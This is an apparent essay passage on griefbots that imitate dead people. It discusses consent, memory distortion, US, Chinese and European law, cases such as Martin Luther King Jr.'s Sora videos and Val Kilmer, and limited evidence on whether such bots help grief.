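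Wales seems to have been unusually careful. She wanted the maximum sentence, but she left that wish out of the words she wrote for her brother. The judge still misread the video. Lang took a scripted statement of general belief in forgiveness to mean that Pelkey forgave his killer. He also treated the script's silence about the length of the sentence as if it revealed Pelkey's view, when Wales had left the subject out because she didn't know that view. If Wales had said in her own voice what she thought her brother believed, Lang could have asked how she knew.

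A person wrote the words, so the case doesn't test whether AI can predict what someone would have said. If a model had generated the statement, it would have included the model's guesses as well as the family's. Kathleen Coleman, a classicist on the same panel, was wary even of scripts by people who knew the dead well, because "nobody is ever completely predictable".

### When survivors are the only check

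*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) gives reasons to be cautious about the obvious way to check a griefbot, which is to ask people who knew the person. Li and Lan, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of someone dead for at least a month. Most had lost a parent or grandparent, and most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

Li and Lan were studying memory and did not measure accuracy, but their interviews show how much users shaped the simulations. One woman told the chatbot about her grandmother's illnesses and youthful regrets but left out anything that might shame the family. Another corrected her simulated father by saying, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way". She also said she would gradually forget how stern and stubborn he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. A man whose simulated uncle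 forgot things blamed his uncle's age, so even a software error could make the likeness more convincing.

The woman with the simulated grandmother once showed the chatbot an old photograph. It replied that the day had been windy and that she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this, and she could no longer ask her grandmother whether it had happened. She wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had invented it.

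Li and Lan recruited participants from online communities that discuss digital mourning, which probably attract people who like the technology. They relied on what users told them and had no comparison group, so the study can't show how often griefbots alter memories.

In a paper of 3 November 2026, the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward warns of "mnemonic distortion". According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), she means that a system's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of how survivors remember that person, and may replace real memories. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. You recognise much of it, so you trust the rest, but some of the new passages are invented and not marked as such. A griefbot likewise presents the person's own words and invented ones in the same voice.

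Ward accepts that memory is already unreliable and that a brother's stories can change how we remember a parent. She thinks the risk from griefbots is distinctive because the software, not the user, makes up the details, and the user has no easy way to check them. You can ask a brother where he heard a story. Ward also thinks the risk depends on how developers design the system, and that even people who only want to feel close to the dead person are exposed to it. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news will come away with a belief about what their father would have thought.

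Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American study in which a chatbot slipped small falsehoods into conversations. Participants formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. But the researchers planted the falsehoods deliberately, and the experiment wasn't about dead relatives.

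Ward's argument also matters for wills and estates, because survivors are often the best witnesses to what someone wanted. Suppose Maria's daughter gets a griefbot of her mother, and a year later the executor asks her whether Maria would have helped the clinic. Her answer may come partly from the griefbot. If the executor also consults the griefbot, the two may agree because the griefbot influenced the daughter. It would be safer to write down what relatives remember before anyone builds a simulation.

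### How much a prediction should count

A prediction shouldn't override a clear instruction, because it is at best evidence of what Maria would have chosen, while the instruction records what she did choose. Otherwise her daughter could build the griefbot Maria had forbidden and use its approval as permission. When an instruction is ambiguous, Maria's own letters are better evidence of what she meant than anything a model generates from them.

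If Maria left no instruction, an untested prediction of her wishes is a reasonable basis for small, easily reversed decisions, such as which photograph to put on a memorial page. It should count for very little in a decision to publish or delete something. Whoever makes that decision should see the passages the prediction is based on and be told plainly how uncertain it is. The prediction should not imitate Maria's voice.

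A prediction would deserve more weight if the system had passed a test while Maria was alive:

1. Maria answers a hundred questions about situations she has never considered and seals her answers. A few months later she answers some of them again, which shows how consistent she is.
2. The developers build the system only from material that predates her answers. For each question, it has to give a probability as well as a prediction.
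3. They compare its accuracy with her daughter's guesses, with the most common answer among similar people, and with the same model without Maria's data.
4. They score separately the questions on which Maria disagrees with most people.
5. They check its probabilities. Of the predictions that it rates as 90 per cent likely, about nine in ten should be right.

If the system did better than all three alternatives, including on Maria's unusual answers, her executor would have a good reason to prefer its predictions to her daughter's guesses on similar questions. Success with questions about charity would be little evidence that it could predict her wishes about private letters. The result would also become less useful over time, because no test could show how Maria's opinions would have changed.

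Nobody tested such a system on Maria, so her agent can't answer for her about the clinic. It could give the executor any letters relevant to the request, including one where she complained that young people were losing the accent, and let the executor and the family decide.

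## Whose permission is needed to make an AI speak as a dead person?

Even a system that predicted a dead person's opinions perfectly might have no right to speak in that person's voice. People who want rules for griefbots, which are chatbots that imitate the dead, disagree about who could allow it. The strictest rule requires the person to have consented while alive. A looser rule lets close relatives consent for someone who left no instructions. The most permissive rule lets anyone imitate a dead person who didn't forbid it.

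Maria forbade a griefbot of herself, so making one would break all three rules. The disagreement is about the much larger number of people who died without saying whether they would allow one, many of them before griefbots were possible.

### What silence permits

The case for requiring consent is that a griefbot makes new statements in a dead person's name. Spitale and Germani point out that a person might be happy for relatives to read their diary but not for an AI to use it this way. American law is already this strict about reproduction after death. Bartholomew (2024) explains in *A Right to Be Left Dead* that nobody can inherit a person's sperm or eggs without clear proof that the person wanted to have children after death. The drawback of requiring consent is that nobody could make a griefbot of a man who died in 2005, even if everyone who knew him was sure he would have loved the idea.

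Relatives already choose the gravestone and the funeral readings, usually without written permission, but there is reason to doubt that they should decide about a griefbot too. In the studies of medical decisions, relatives predicted a patient's choice correctly only about two times in three. Those relatives weren't asking for anything themselves, whereas a son who wants to hear his father's voice again would be judging his own request.

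One Epicurean argument for the permissive rule, made by Dakota Digital Academy, is that the dead can't experience being imitated, so a "ghostbot" can't be bad for them. Even if that is right, it doesn't address harm to survivors. An ex-boyfriend murdered Drew Crecente's daughter Jennifer in 2006. In 2024 Crecente discovered that a stranger had made a chatbot of her on Character.AI, where users create and share chatbots. According to van Kempen and colleagues, the company acknowledged after a public outcry that the chatbot broke its policies. A rule that allows imitation "unless forbidden" would not have protected Jennifer, who died long before anyone would have thought of forbidding it.

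### Consent from the user as well

Consent from the dead person may not be enough either. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) proposes a principle of mutual consent, under which both the person represented and the person meant to talk to the griefbot must agree. The paper uses invented cases to explain why.

In one scenario, Bianca uploads her late grandmother Laura's messages to an app, which convincingly imitates Laura, including her accent and typing errors. The free version carries advertisements. One evening, while Bianca is cooking carbonara from her grandmother's recipe, the imitation advises her to order it from a delivery service instead. Laura died before such apps were widely known and never agreed to any of this. Bianca had thought her grandmother wouldn't mind, but she hadn't expected the imitation to advertise to her.

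In the other case, the missing consent is the survivors'. Henry, who is dying, secretly builds a griefbot of himself and pays for twenty years of service. After the funeral, his two adult children receive an email inviting them to talk to it. His son ignores the link and gets a stream of reminders, some written by the griefbot. When his daughter asks the company to switch it off, the company refuses because its contract was with Henry. But Henry's consent to being imitated gives him no right to his children's attention.

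Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska don't think an outright ban on recreating relatives and friends is feasible, partly because a company would find it hard to verify what a dead person had agreed to. They suggest that companies ask users building a griefbot whether the dead person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered or left instructions about their belongings. This might make a hesitant granddaughter reconsider, but it wouldn't stop someone who had already decided. In practice, their consent requirement is strict for the user, whom the company can ask, and much weaker for the dead.

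Consent is also limited in scope. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found little public information about consent or authority in 82 of 93 services, and argues that permission given once can't settle everything that happens later. The company may replace the underlying model, a nephew may inherit the account, or a private video may spread online. A woman who agreed to be imitated by a text chatbot for her husband hasn't agreed to be imitated in a talking video for his second wife. Useful consent would therefore specify who may use the imitation, for which purposes and in which forms, when that use must end, and who can shut it down.

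### What Americans would accept

If most people leave no instructions, it makes sense to ask what most of them would have wanted. Arbel and Lopez (2025), in *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, asked the public this in a nationwide US survey. Respondents broadly supported educational uses and family-controlled memorials, but overwhelmingly rejected commercial and political uses, even when relatives backed them.

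Arbel and Lopez want probate courts, which oversee wills and estates, to adopt these preferences as a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that someone who left no instructions permitted family memorials and educational uses, but anyone with contrary evidence could overturn that assumption. All other uses would need the person's explicit consent.

The political part of this rule would be hard on some sympathetic families. Joaquin Oliver was seventeen when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents, who campaign for gun control, had an AI version of him made, and in 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it. Under the presumption, they would have needed their son's explicit consent. But a rule that exempted them would also have to exempt people with less appealing causes. AlphaGalileo's *Artificially Alive* describes the worry of the researchers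 Divon and Pentzold that someone could use an imitation of the activist Charlie Kirk to keep spreading his ideology to new audiences, without his being able to refuse.

Other evidence favours a stricter default. In August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from the texts, recordings and images she left. The respondents' views depended heavily on what they knew about her wishes:

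| What respondents were told | Share who found the recreation socially acceptable |
| --- | --- |
| Catherine's wishes are unknown | 11% |
| Her wishes are unknown, but her parents agree | 27% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% |

When respondents imagined themselves in Catherine's place, 59 per cent opposed their own recreation and 28 per cent would have agreed to it. This is an argument for prohibiting recreation by default. If the law forbids it unless people opt in, about 28 people in every hundred have to record their wishes to get what they want, compared with 59 if the law allows it unless they opt out. Many of those 59 will never do so.

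The experiment used a small online sample and excluded the roughly one person in three who failed a comprehension question. Its case also involved friends and an android, which may explain why people were so much less welcoming than in Arbel and Lopez's survey. A widow who wants a private chatbot is asking for less. The experiment shows most clearly that an explicit refusal matters. Hardly anyone would accept the recreation once Catherine had said no, while parental permission made a modest difference when she had said nothing.

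### The laws in December 2026

Laskor, Owen and Charlesworth, in *Multi-stakeholder perspectives on governing innovation in the digital afterlife*, interviewed 69 people with a stake in AI recreations of the dead and found widespread support for regulating them. Most existing law was written for other purposes. In the United States, it grew out of the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. About half the states extend this right beyond death, for periods from twenty years in Virginia to a hundred in Indiana and Oklahoma. In Tennessee, it can last indefinitely, as long as someone keeps using the dead person's identity commercially.

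| Place | Who is protected | How long after death | Against what | Does a private person's refusal stop a relative's private griefbot? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death | 70 years | Merchandise, advertising, and digital replicas in films and recordings | No |
| New York | Performers, and others whose identity had commercial value | 40 years | Merchandise and advertising; for performers, also digital replicas in performances | No |
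| Louisiana | Every individual | 50 years | Commercial use, including digital replicas | No |
| Denmark (2025 proposal) | Everyone | 50 years | Sharing realistic imitations with the public | No |
| China | Everyone | No fixed term, but only close relatives can sue | Violations of name, portrait, reputation or privacy | Unclear |
| European Union | The dead have no rights under EU data protection law | Left to member states | Some AI imitations need a label | Left to member states |

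In law, a digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real person's voice or appearance. California's older law did little about replicas in films. The California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024) summarises that law as covering merchandise and advertising. It exempted most expressive works unless, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains, the use amounted to advertising a product. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites the case of James Dean, whom producers cast in a new film in 2019, 64 years after his death. AB 1836, in force since January 2025, closed much of this gap. Wolff explains in *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* that anyone who makes or distributes a replica of a protected dead person in a film or sound recording now needs the rights holder's consent, and otherwise risks liability of $10,000 or the actual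 damage, whichever is greater. The law still exempts news, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as documentaries and biographical works, unless these last two give the false impression that the dead person took part.

New York created its right in 2020. In December 2025 its governor signed bill S8391. According to LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, the bill amends the definitions of deceased performers, deceased personalities and digital replicas. Louisiana's 2022 law is broader in that it gives a right to every individual, not only the famous, but it covers only commercial use.

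Publicity rights pass to heirs like other property, so heirs can sell what the dead person might have wanted to withhold. The law is close to the reverse of what Arbel and Lopez's respondents preferred. A daughter who inherits her father's publicity rights can license his face for an advertisement, which most people would reject. The law doesn't cover private memorials, which most people would accept, so her brother can make one even if their father forbade it. A lawyer interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) thought the American framework was poorly equipped to deal with the harm a "deadbot grandmother" might do by reciting advertisements to her family.

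In 2025, Denmark's government proposed giving everyone, famous or not, control over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. The proposal targets imitations shared with the public, so it would apply to a stranger who posted a deepfake video of Maria, but not to her daughter talking to a griefbot of her mother at home.

China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over the misuse of the person's name, portrait or reputation. If there are none, other close relatives may sue. Spitale and Germani report that when fans made an AI video of the singer Qiao Renliang, his parents objected that nobody had asked them and that the video "exposed scars". The code suits a case like theirs, where the family opposes the imitators, but it helps much less when the relative with the right to sue made the imitation. China's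 2022 rules on synthetic media also require providers to tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit, but don't explain how to do this when the person is dead.

European data protection law leaves rules on dead people's data to the member states, whose rules differ. France allows people to leave directions about what companies should do with their data after death. For ten years after a person's death, Germany requires the close relatives' consent to publish that person's picture. The EU's AI Act, which requires labels on deepfakes, defines them as imitations of "existing persons". Van Kempen and colleagues think this leaves out the dead, though "existing" could also mean "real" rather than "alive". This matters less than it seems, because viewers would learn from a label that the dead person isn't really speaking, but the label wouldn't establish that the person had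 agreed.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and Val Kilmer

Companies' own rules often matter more than these laws. In 2021 OpenAI cut off Project December, a site on which a man had talked to a simulation of his dead fiancée. By 2023 OpenAI's policy allowed simulations of people if the person had explicitly consented or the simulation was clearly labelled as one, with an exception for historical public figures.

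The exception caused trouble two years later. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025, living people had to opt in before others could use their likeness, but anyone could depict historical figures. Users soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him at the estate's request. OpenAI acknowledged strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Representatives of other dead figures could also ask OpenAI to block depictions of them.

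This was the permissive rule with an opt-out for families. King, who was murdered in 1968, couldn't have left instructions about Sora, and someone whose descendants had died out or didn't know about it had nobody to opt out for them. A family's permission is also not the same as the dead person's. In 2018 the company that manages the estate's rights licensed a recording of one of King's last sermons for a truck advertisement at the Super Bowl. In another part of that sermon, King had warned his congregation about advertisers who persuade people to spend too much on cars.

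There is much better evidence of what Val Kilmer wanted. Kilmer died in April 2025 and appears through AI in the film *As Deep as the Grave*, reportedly for more than an hour, according to ElderLawAnswers, a website on legal planning for old age. He had accepted the role before he died and had previously authorised an AI reconstruction of his voice, and his family said he would have wanted to complete the film. His estate consented and was paid.

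None of these is consent to this performance. An actor who accepts a role expects to decide how to play it, and Kilmer was alive to approve or reject the results of the earlier voice project. The family's testimony comes from people connected with an estate that was paid. But the three kinds of evidence support one another, and they concern this film and a part he had chosen. They would be a poor basis for putting him in a different film ten years from now. Under California law, the estate's consent alone would have been enough.

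### The right to be left dead

Bartholomew proposes a new kind of right for cases like these, modelled on the "right to be let alone" that Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended in 1890. He thinks lawmakers have gone wrong by giving the dead the same publicity rights as the living. A dead actor can't feel embarrassed, and an audience that knows he is dead is less likely to believe that he endorsed a brand of car. The new right would differ from most existing ones in three ways:

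- **Instructions would count.** Platforms would have to offer people a simple way to have all their data deleted at death and kept even from their families. People could also give up the right, so that anyone could use their likeness.
- **It would last twenty years.** This is about one generation.
- **It would cover only people who had made commercial use of their identity while alive.** Anyone else's likeness would be free to use from the day they died.

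Bartholomew's proposed twenty-year term is meant to protect culture. He argues that new art often comes from a generation reacting against the one before it, and that estates which control a star's image for decades prefer to repeat what already sold. James Dean's heirs had control until September 2025 under California's seventy-year term, but would have lost it in 1975 under Bartholomew's. He keeps some protection because without it companies would rush to exploit a star in the week of the funeral. Twenty years also gives heirs a reason to collect and preserve old recordings, and gives studios time to finish interrupted films, such as *Furious 7*, which was still being made when Paul Walker died.

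The commercial requirement is much harder to defend. It would protect an actor who had advertised watches from replicas, but not a poet who had turned down every advertiser. Bartholomew concedes that this conflicts with the wishes of people who want no commercial use of their identity before or after death, but he thinks those wishes should give way, partly so that researchers can use the faces and voices of the dead. The Supreme Court of Georgia took the opposite view in a 1982 case about plastic busts of King, holding that someone who avoids exploiting his image in life deserves at least as much protection after death as someone who profits from it. Under Bartholomew's proposal, any right King's family had would have expired in 1988, so they could not have used it against Sora.

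Despite its name, then, the right would not let most people forbid an AI imitation of themselves. Maria never sold her voice, so her refusal would carry no weight under the part of the proposal on likenesses. The part on deletion would help her more, because a griefbot is built from material the person left behind. But she also wants her grandmother's songs preserved, so she couldn't order everything destroyed.

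Any such right is open to objections on grounds of free expression, which get stronger the longer the right lasts. Historians need to be able to revise a dead person's reputation, which is one reason defamation law generally doesn't protect the dead. Families tend to approve of flattering portraits. Ava DuVernay had to paraphrase King's speeches for her film *Selma* (2014) because his estate had already licensed them to another film-maker. Copyright kept her from using his exact words, but an estate with a veto over his face and voice could have prevented more than that.

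Satire also complicates the question of permission. In 2001 the Supreme Court of California considered an artist who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges, a comedy act whose members were all dead. The court held that the constitution protects works that transform a likeness into something new, but that his drawings were too literal to qualify. AI satire is often funny because its target looks and sounds real, so a judge who considered only the image could miss what the satirist had added. But comedy that imitates a dead person isn't always satire. In 2024 the podcast *Dudesy* released an hour of stand-up in an imitation of the voice of George Carlin, who had died in 2008. It was labelled as an impersonation, but it mostly gave audiences more comedy in Carlin's style. His estate sued, and the podcasters agreed to take it down.

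California's exemptions suggest a workable compromise. A comedian in a wig, an actor in a biographical film and a cartoon of a dead president shouldn't need anyone's permission, because it is obvious that somebody else is speaking. The case for requiring consent is strongest when an imitation is realistic, speaks in the first person and could pass as the dead person's own words, or when someone sells it as a substitute for the person.

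### Can a clause in a will stop an imitation?

A will can help prevent commercial use in a state that recognises publicity rights after death. People can leave those rights to somebody they trust, with instructions to refuse all offers. The comedian Robin Williams, who died in 2014, put his into a trust that forbids commercial use of his name, voice or likeness for twenty-five years, after which they go to a charitable foundation he created. Bartholomew reports concerns that this arrangement may not spare the family a large tax bill, and that the charity may have a duty to make money from the rights. The trust also didn't stop amateurs from making AI videos of Williams. In October 2025 his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending them to her.

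A clause in a will is much weaker against a private griefbot. A will disposes of what a person owned, and no American state clearly treats a private imitation as an invasion of anything Maria owned. Her daughter doesn't need to inherit anything to make a griefbot, because she is free to play the messages on her own phone, and in 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a system that could clone a voice from fifteen seconds of speech. A relative can also build a griefbot before anyone has read the will. ElderLawAnswers concludes that it is uncertain whether an estate plan can prevent an "AI resurrection". *Who Owns the Dead?* (Pacheco da Silva, Feferbaum and Suhurt Salgado, 2026) finds wills inadequate as a general way to govern digital replicas in Brazil.

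Lawyers should probably draft the clause anyway. Samuel Hoy Brown recommends in a 2024 law review article that wills expressly permit or forbid imitation, according to a 2025 Jotwell review. A written refusal would defeat the presumption that Arbel and Lopez propose, and it would give a company a clear reason to refuse a customer. The refusal can also have some legal force if Maria attaches it to something she does own. She could leave her daughter money on condition that the daughter never makes a griefbot, and name a cousin to receive the money if the daughter makes one. A court might well uphold this, since it interferes with the daughter's life far less than a condition about whom to marry. But it would work only if the cousin found out and was willing to sue a bereaved relative.

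Controlling the recordings is more effective than any of this. Maria's agent holds hundreds of hours of her voice, and it can refuse to release them for a purpose she ruled out. She could also leave the recordings to someone other than her daughter, with permission for the family to listen but not to copy. Her daughter could still make a crude imitation from old voicemails, unless the companies that sell griefbots also checked for refusals. They could use a shared register where people record a refusal while alive, much as some countries let people register an objection to organ donation. Looking up a name on the register is much easier than verifying a dead person's consent, which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska rightly say companies would struggle to do.

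## Should the needs of the bereaved outweigh the dead person's wishes?

If companies that sell griefbots checked a shared register, they would find Maria's refusal there. Her daughter could still ask them for an exception. She has hardly slept since the funeral, and a company could have an imitation of her mother ready by the evening. Suppose nobody else would ever hear it. Then the only objections are Maria's instruction and any harm the griefbot might do to her daughter.

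If people can harm or wrong the dead, Maria has a fairly serious complaint, since the instruction concerns her own voice and she gave it deliberately. But Dees allowed that other people's urgent needs could outweigh even a wish that was central to someone's life. So even someone who thinks the dead can be harmed or wronged has to ask how badly the daughter needs the griefbot.

Someone who honors the wishes of the dead for the sake of the living has to weigh the daughter's relief against other people's confidence that their own refusals will be honored. An exception for grief would cover nearly everyone who wants a griefbot of a relative, so a refusal would protect people mainly from strangers and advertisers.

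A sceptic like Lam would ask only what is best for the living. That favours the daughter if the griefbot helps her, but not if she ends up talking to it until four in the morning. People who believe the dead remain members of a community would give neither Maria nor her daughter the only say. The Confucian texts limited both obedience to the dead and mourning for them when these would harm the living, so relatives who thought this way would want to know whether a griefbot was good for the daughter.

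### Sixteen conversations in Colorado

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have watched people use griefbots for the first time (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Conversations with the Dead*). They recruited 16 adults aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend and were willing to talk to an imitation. Each participant described the dead person's character and way of talking in a short questionnaire. Then, during a video call, they typed messages to two versions of the griefbot in random order, for about twenty minutes each. One version spoke *as* the dead person, and the other spoke *about* them, like a family archivist. A researcher whom the participants had met at the start pasted each message into GPT-4, checked the answer and sent it back, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

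Most of the 16 participants in CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost* preferred the version that spoke as the dead person. A woman of 32, talking to an imitation of her grandmother, said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". Participants forgave factual mistakes more easily than wording the dead person wouldn't have used. One man never regained interest after his stepfather's imitation greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have. All 16 said they would use the technology again, but almost all feared what it might do to their grieving relatives. One woman, whose own session had moved her, thought her brother "could get addicted to trying to figure it out".

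A woman whose mother had died preferred the version that spoke about her mother, because it "felt less like impersonating". This might suit Maria's daughter too, since Maria forbade a machine that speaks as her but not one that describes her. However, several participants started calling this version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself, so Maria's daughter might also soon treat it as her mother.

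The study doesn't show whether griefbots help people grieve. It had no comparison group, didn't measure grief, and gave each participant only one session. Thirteen of the 16 had lost the person at least two years earlier, and ten had chosen a grandparent, so few resembled a daughter who has just buried her mother.

Interviews with people who used chatbots for longer are also fairly positive. Li and Lan's interviewees in China mostly liked their simulations. Popular Science's *Do ‘griefbots’ help mourners deal with loss?* describes interviews with ten mourners who used chatbots, five of them to simulate the person who had died. Most used the chatbots for less than a year, as a transitional stage. But people who found a chatbot useless or upsetting probably stopped early, so they are less likely to appear in such studies.

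### Comfort tonight and grief next year

Many therapists once thought that mourners had to detach themselves from the dead. According to the theory of continuing bonds, a lasting inner relationship with the dead person can be a healthy part of grief. A widow might keep her husband's coat, ask his photograph for advice or feel that he is in the room.

*The impact of continuing bonds following bereavement* (Hewson, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of such bonds. It found that they comfort most people but distress a minority, particularly after a violent death or a relationship full of conflict. Externalised bonds, such as hallucinating the dead person's voice, were more closely associated with distress and complicated grief than internalised ones, such as drawing on memories.

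A griefbot with Maria's voice looks more like an externalised bond, which is a reason for caution. The comparison is loose, though, because a griefbot user chooses to open an app and usually knows what it is, while people don't choose to hallucinate. The association may also arise because worse grief makes people more likely to hear voices. Hewson and colleagues concluded that too few studies had followed mourners over time to establish the long-term effects of any of these bonds.

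In one reviewed study, continuing bonds with the dead lowered people's mood soon after the loss but improved it later. If griefbots work the same way, the weeks after a funeral would be the worst time to start using one, though people may want one most then.

*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a different theory, the dual-process model, which describes healthy grieving as moving back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding a life without the dead person. People who get stuck on either side are at greater risk of prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for severe grief that lasts at least six or twelve months, depending on the diagnostic manual. A griefbot might help Maria's daughter face her loss, or it might take up evenings she would otherwise have spent with friends.

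Hatherley and colleagues suggest that therapists could use griefbots in the empty-chair exercise, in which a patient talks to a chair as if the dead person were sitting in it. They don't claim that anyone has shown this to be safe or effective. In Nautilus' *Should we bring the dead back to life*, researchers similarly suggest that virtual reality might help patients who avoid all thought of the dead person. They would allow it only under clinical supervision, because someone in deep grief could become attached to the likeness. The ordinary exercise needs only a chair, so Maria's daughter could do it without going against her mother's refusal.

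Most people's grief eases without treatment. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* puts the rate of prolonged grief disorder at about 9.8 per cent after a natural death and 49 per cent after an unnatural or traumatic one. A company could therefore truthfully report that most of its customers felt better after a year, even if its griefbot hadn't helped them. Only a comparison with similar people who didn't use the griefbot would show whether it helped.

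No randomised trial of griefbots seems to exist. *Care of Bereaved Persons* (Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione, 2026) reviewed randomised trials of help for the bereaved, searching up to September 2025. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) says the review included 169 trials, covering psychotherapy, support groups, medication, writing, music and several other kinds of help, but mentions no imitations of the dead. Individual psychotherapy reduced symptoms of grief and depression, although many of the trials had a substantial risk of bias.

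*Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also reports reduced symptoms, but its 30 articles include online therapy and support groups, so the reduction can't be attributed to griefbots. *AI-Assisted Grief-Focused Guided Narrative Writing for Subclinical Prolonged Grief Disorder* (Tundra Space, 2026) lists a Chinese trial with 126 bereaved adolescents that should finish in May 2027. The trial tests AI that helps people write about grief and doesn't imitate anyone.

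Even a good trial would need a defensible measure of success. *Never say goodbye* (2026) criticises the idea of a "normal" grief that technology can restore. A widow who talks to a griefbot every Sunday for ten years, and otherwise lives as she likes, may not need treatment.

So far, the evidence indicates that many volunteers find griefbots comforting while they use them. Nobody knows whether Maria's daughter would be better or worse off a year after using one. This makes it hard to justify overriding Maria's wishes for her daughter's sake, especially when psychotherapy has much better evidence behind it and doesn't require imitating anyone.

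### What an outsider can find out

The griefbot may affect people other than the daughter. Suppose Maria's sister hears about it and can't bear the idea. She has no account with the company, so she looks on its website for a way to object.

Shi and DiFranzo's audit of 93 services suggests that she probably wouldn't find much. They read what anyone can see without signing up, such as product pages, terms of service, privacy policies and app-store listings, and one researcher coded each service. They classed information as thin if it was missing, ambiguous or too general for a reader to work out what the company would do.

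| Subject on which public information was thin | All 93 services | The 53 services for dead people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent or authority to create | 82 | 51 |
| Objection or redress | 82 | 49 |
| Deletion or export | 77 | 45 |

Of the other 40 services, 17 were for dead pets and 23 copied voices, faces or personalities, which customers might later use to imitate someone who has died. The 53 also include 24 ordinary memorial sites, so the figures cover more than griefbots.

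Of the 93 services, 52 offered only a general way to report a problem, 12 gave just an email address, and 18 offered nothing. The remaining 11 had a clearer procedure for complaints about impersonation or for taking material down. Many services promised comfort, healing or closure, and 40 of these gave no explicit crisis resource, such as a helpline.

The audit examined only public documents. A company may handle complaints well without describing the process on its website, and Shi and DiFranzo didn't submit any complaints or test whether deletion worked. They also searched mainly in English, so their results are of little use for judging the large Chinese market. But Maria's sister can't see a company's private controls either, so she would have to rely on its public pages.

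### Four imitations and who could object

Shi and DiFranzo also compare four cases in which people had very different grounds for making an imitation. James Vlahos began recording interviews with his father, John, after John received a terminal diagnosis. He used about a dozen hours of them to build the Dadbot, a chatbot that selected from stories, jokes and songs and could play John's own recordings. John took part, so James's authority clearly came from him. After that, James controlled the Dadbot himself, and the public record doesn't describe any procedure for another relative to have it changed or switched off.

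Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, worked with the company Eternos on an imitation of himself. He recorded 300 phrases to have his voice cloned and answered questions about his life. Unlike the Dadbot, the imitation could say new things. According to a German report, it would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it. This gave her more power than a right to complain, though the company would have to carry out her decision. She wasn't sure that she would ever use it, and Bommer's consent to being imitated couldn't settle whether it would comfort her.

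Joshua Barbeau used Project December to talk to a simulation of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of a rare liver disease at twenty-three. He built it from old texts and Facebook messages, without any documented permission from her. His authority came from having the messages and knowing her well. Hatherley and colleagues quote him as saying, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica", and comparing grief to knots that can come undone if you pull them the right way. Pereira could no longer object to the words the software gave her. The public accounts don't mention an objection from her family or a way for them to seek a review, so the family's silence isn't evidence that they agreed.

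The 2024 AI videos of Qiao Renliang, the singer whose parents objected, came from people who had neither his permission nor a close relationship with him. The video was already circulating when his father asked for it to be taken down. It was reportedly removed later, though Shi and DiFranzo couldn't confirm that every copy was gone.

None of the four is known to have refused beforehand. Barbeau's case is closest to that of Maria's daughter, because he made a private imitation out of love, using messages he already had. But Barbeau could only guess what Pereira would have thought, while Maria's daughter knows what her mother wanted.

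### A review without a veto

Shi and DiFranzo propose that people affected by an imitation should be able to ask the company to review it. These people would include relatives, people whose own letters or photographs were used to make it, and people who come across it in public. The company would have to preserve the disputed material, say who authorised the imitation and explain its decision. It could also pause the imitation while it investigates, but nobody who complained would have an automatic veto.

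A review avoids two bad results. If every relative had a veto, an estranged brother could take a griefbot away from a widow whose husband had made it for her. If relatives had no say, the first person to upload the recordings would decide for the whole family. It also allows smaller remedies. Maria's sister might be satisfied if the company removed the letters she had written to Maria, and a relative who objected to the cloned voice might accept a version that only plays recordings.

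The proposal establishes who should be heard but not how to decide between them. The company would judge disputes between a paying customer and someone who pays it nothing, so it would have an obvious reason to favour the customer. It would also need a rule for cases where a relative produces the dead person's refusal.

### When families overrule an organ donor

British hospitals have long faced a similar conflict over organ donation. In UK law, a person's recorded decision to donate is enough, but staff still consult the family and usually don't proceed if the family objects. According to Kidney Care UK's *NHS Blood and Transplant calls on people to register their decision*, in the latest year 167 families overruled a relative's registered or expressed decision to donate. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual PDA report* (2025) counted 175 in the year to March 2025.

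These families are a minority. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that almost 90 per cent of families supported donation when they knew their relative had made their wishes clear. Overall, only 57 per cent of families consented in 2025/26, down from 69 per cent five years earlier. Kidney Care UK adds that 602 families didn't support donation when their relative had recorded no decision and the law therefore presumed consent. Together with the 167, they represented more than 2,000 missed transplant opportunities.

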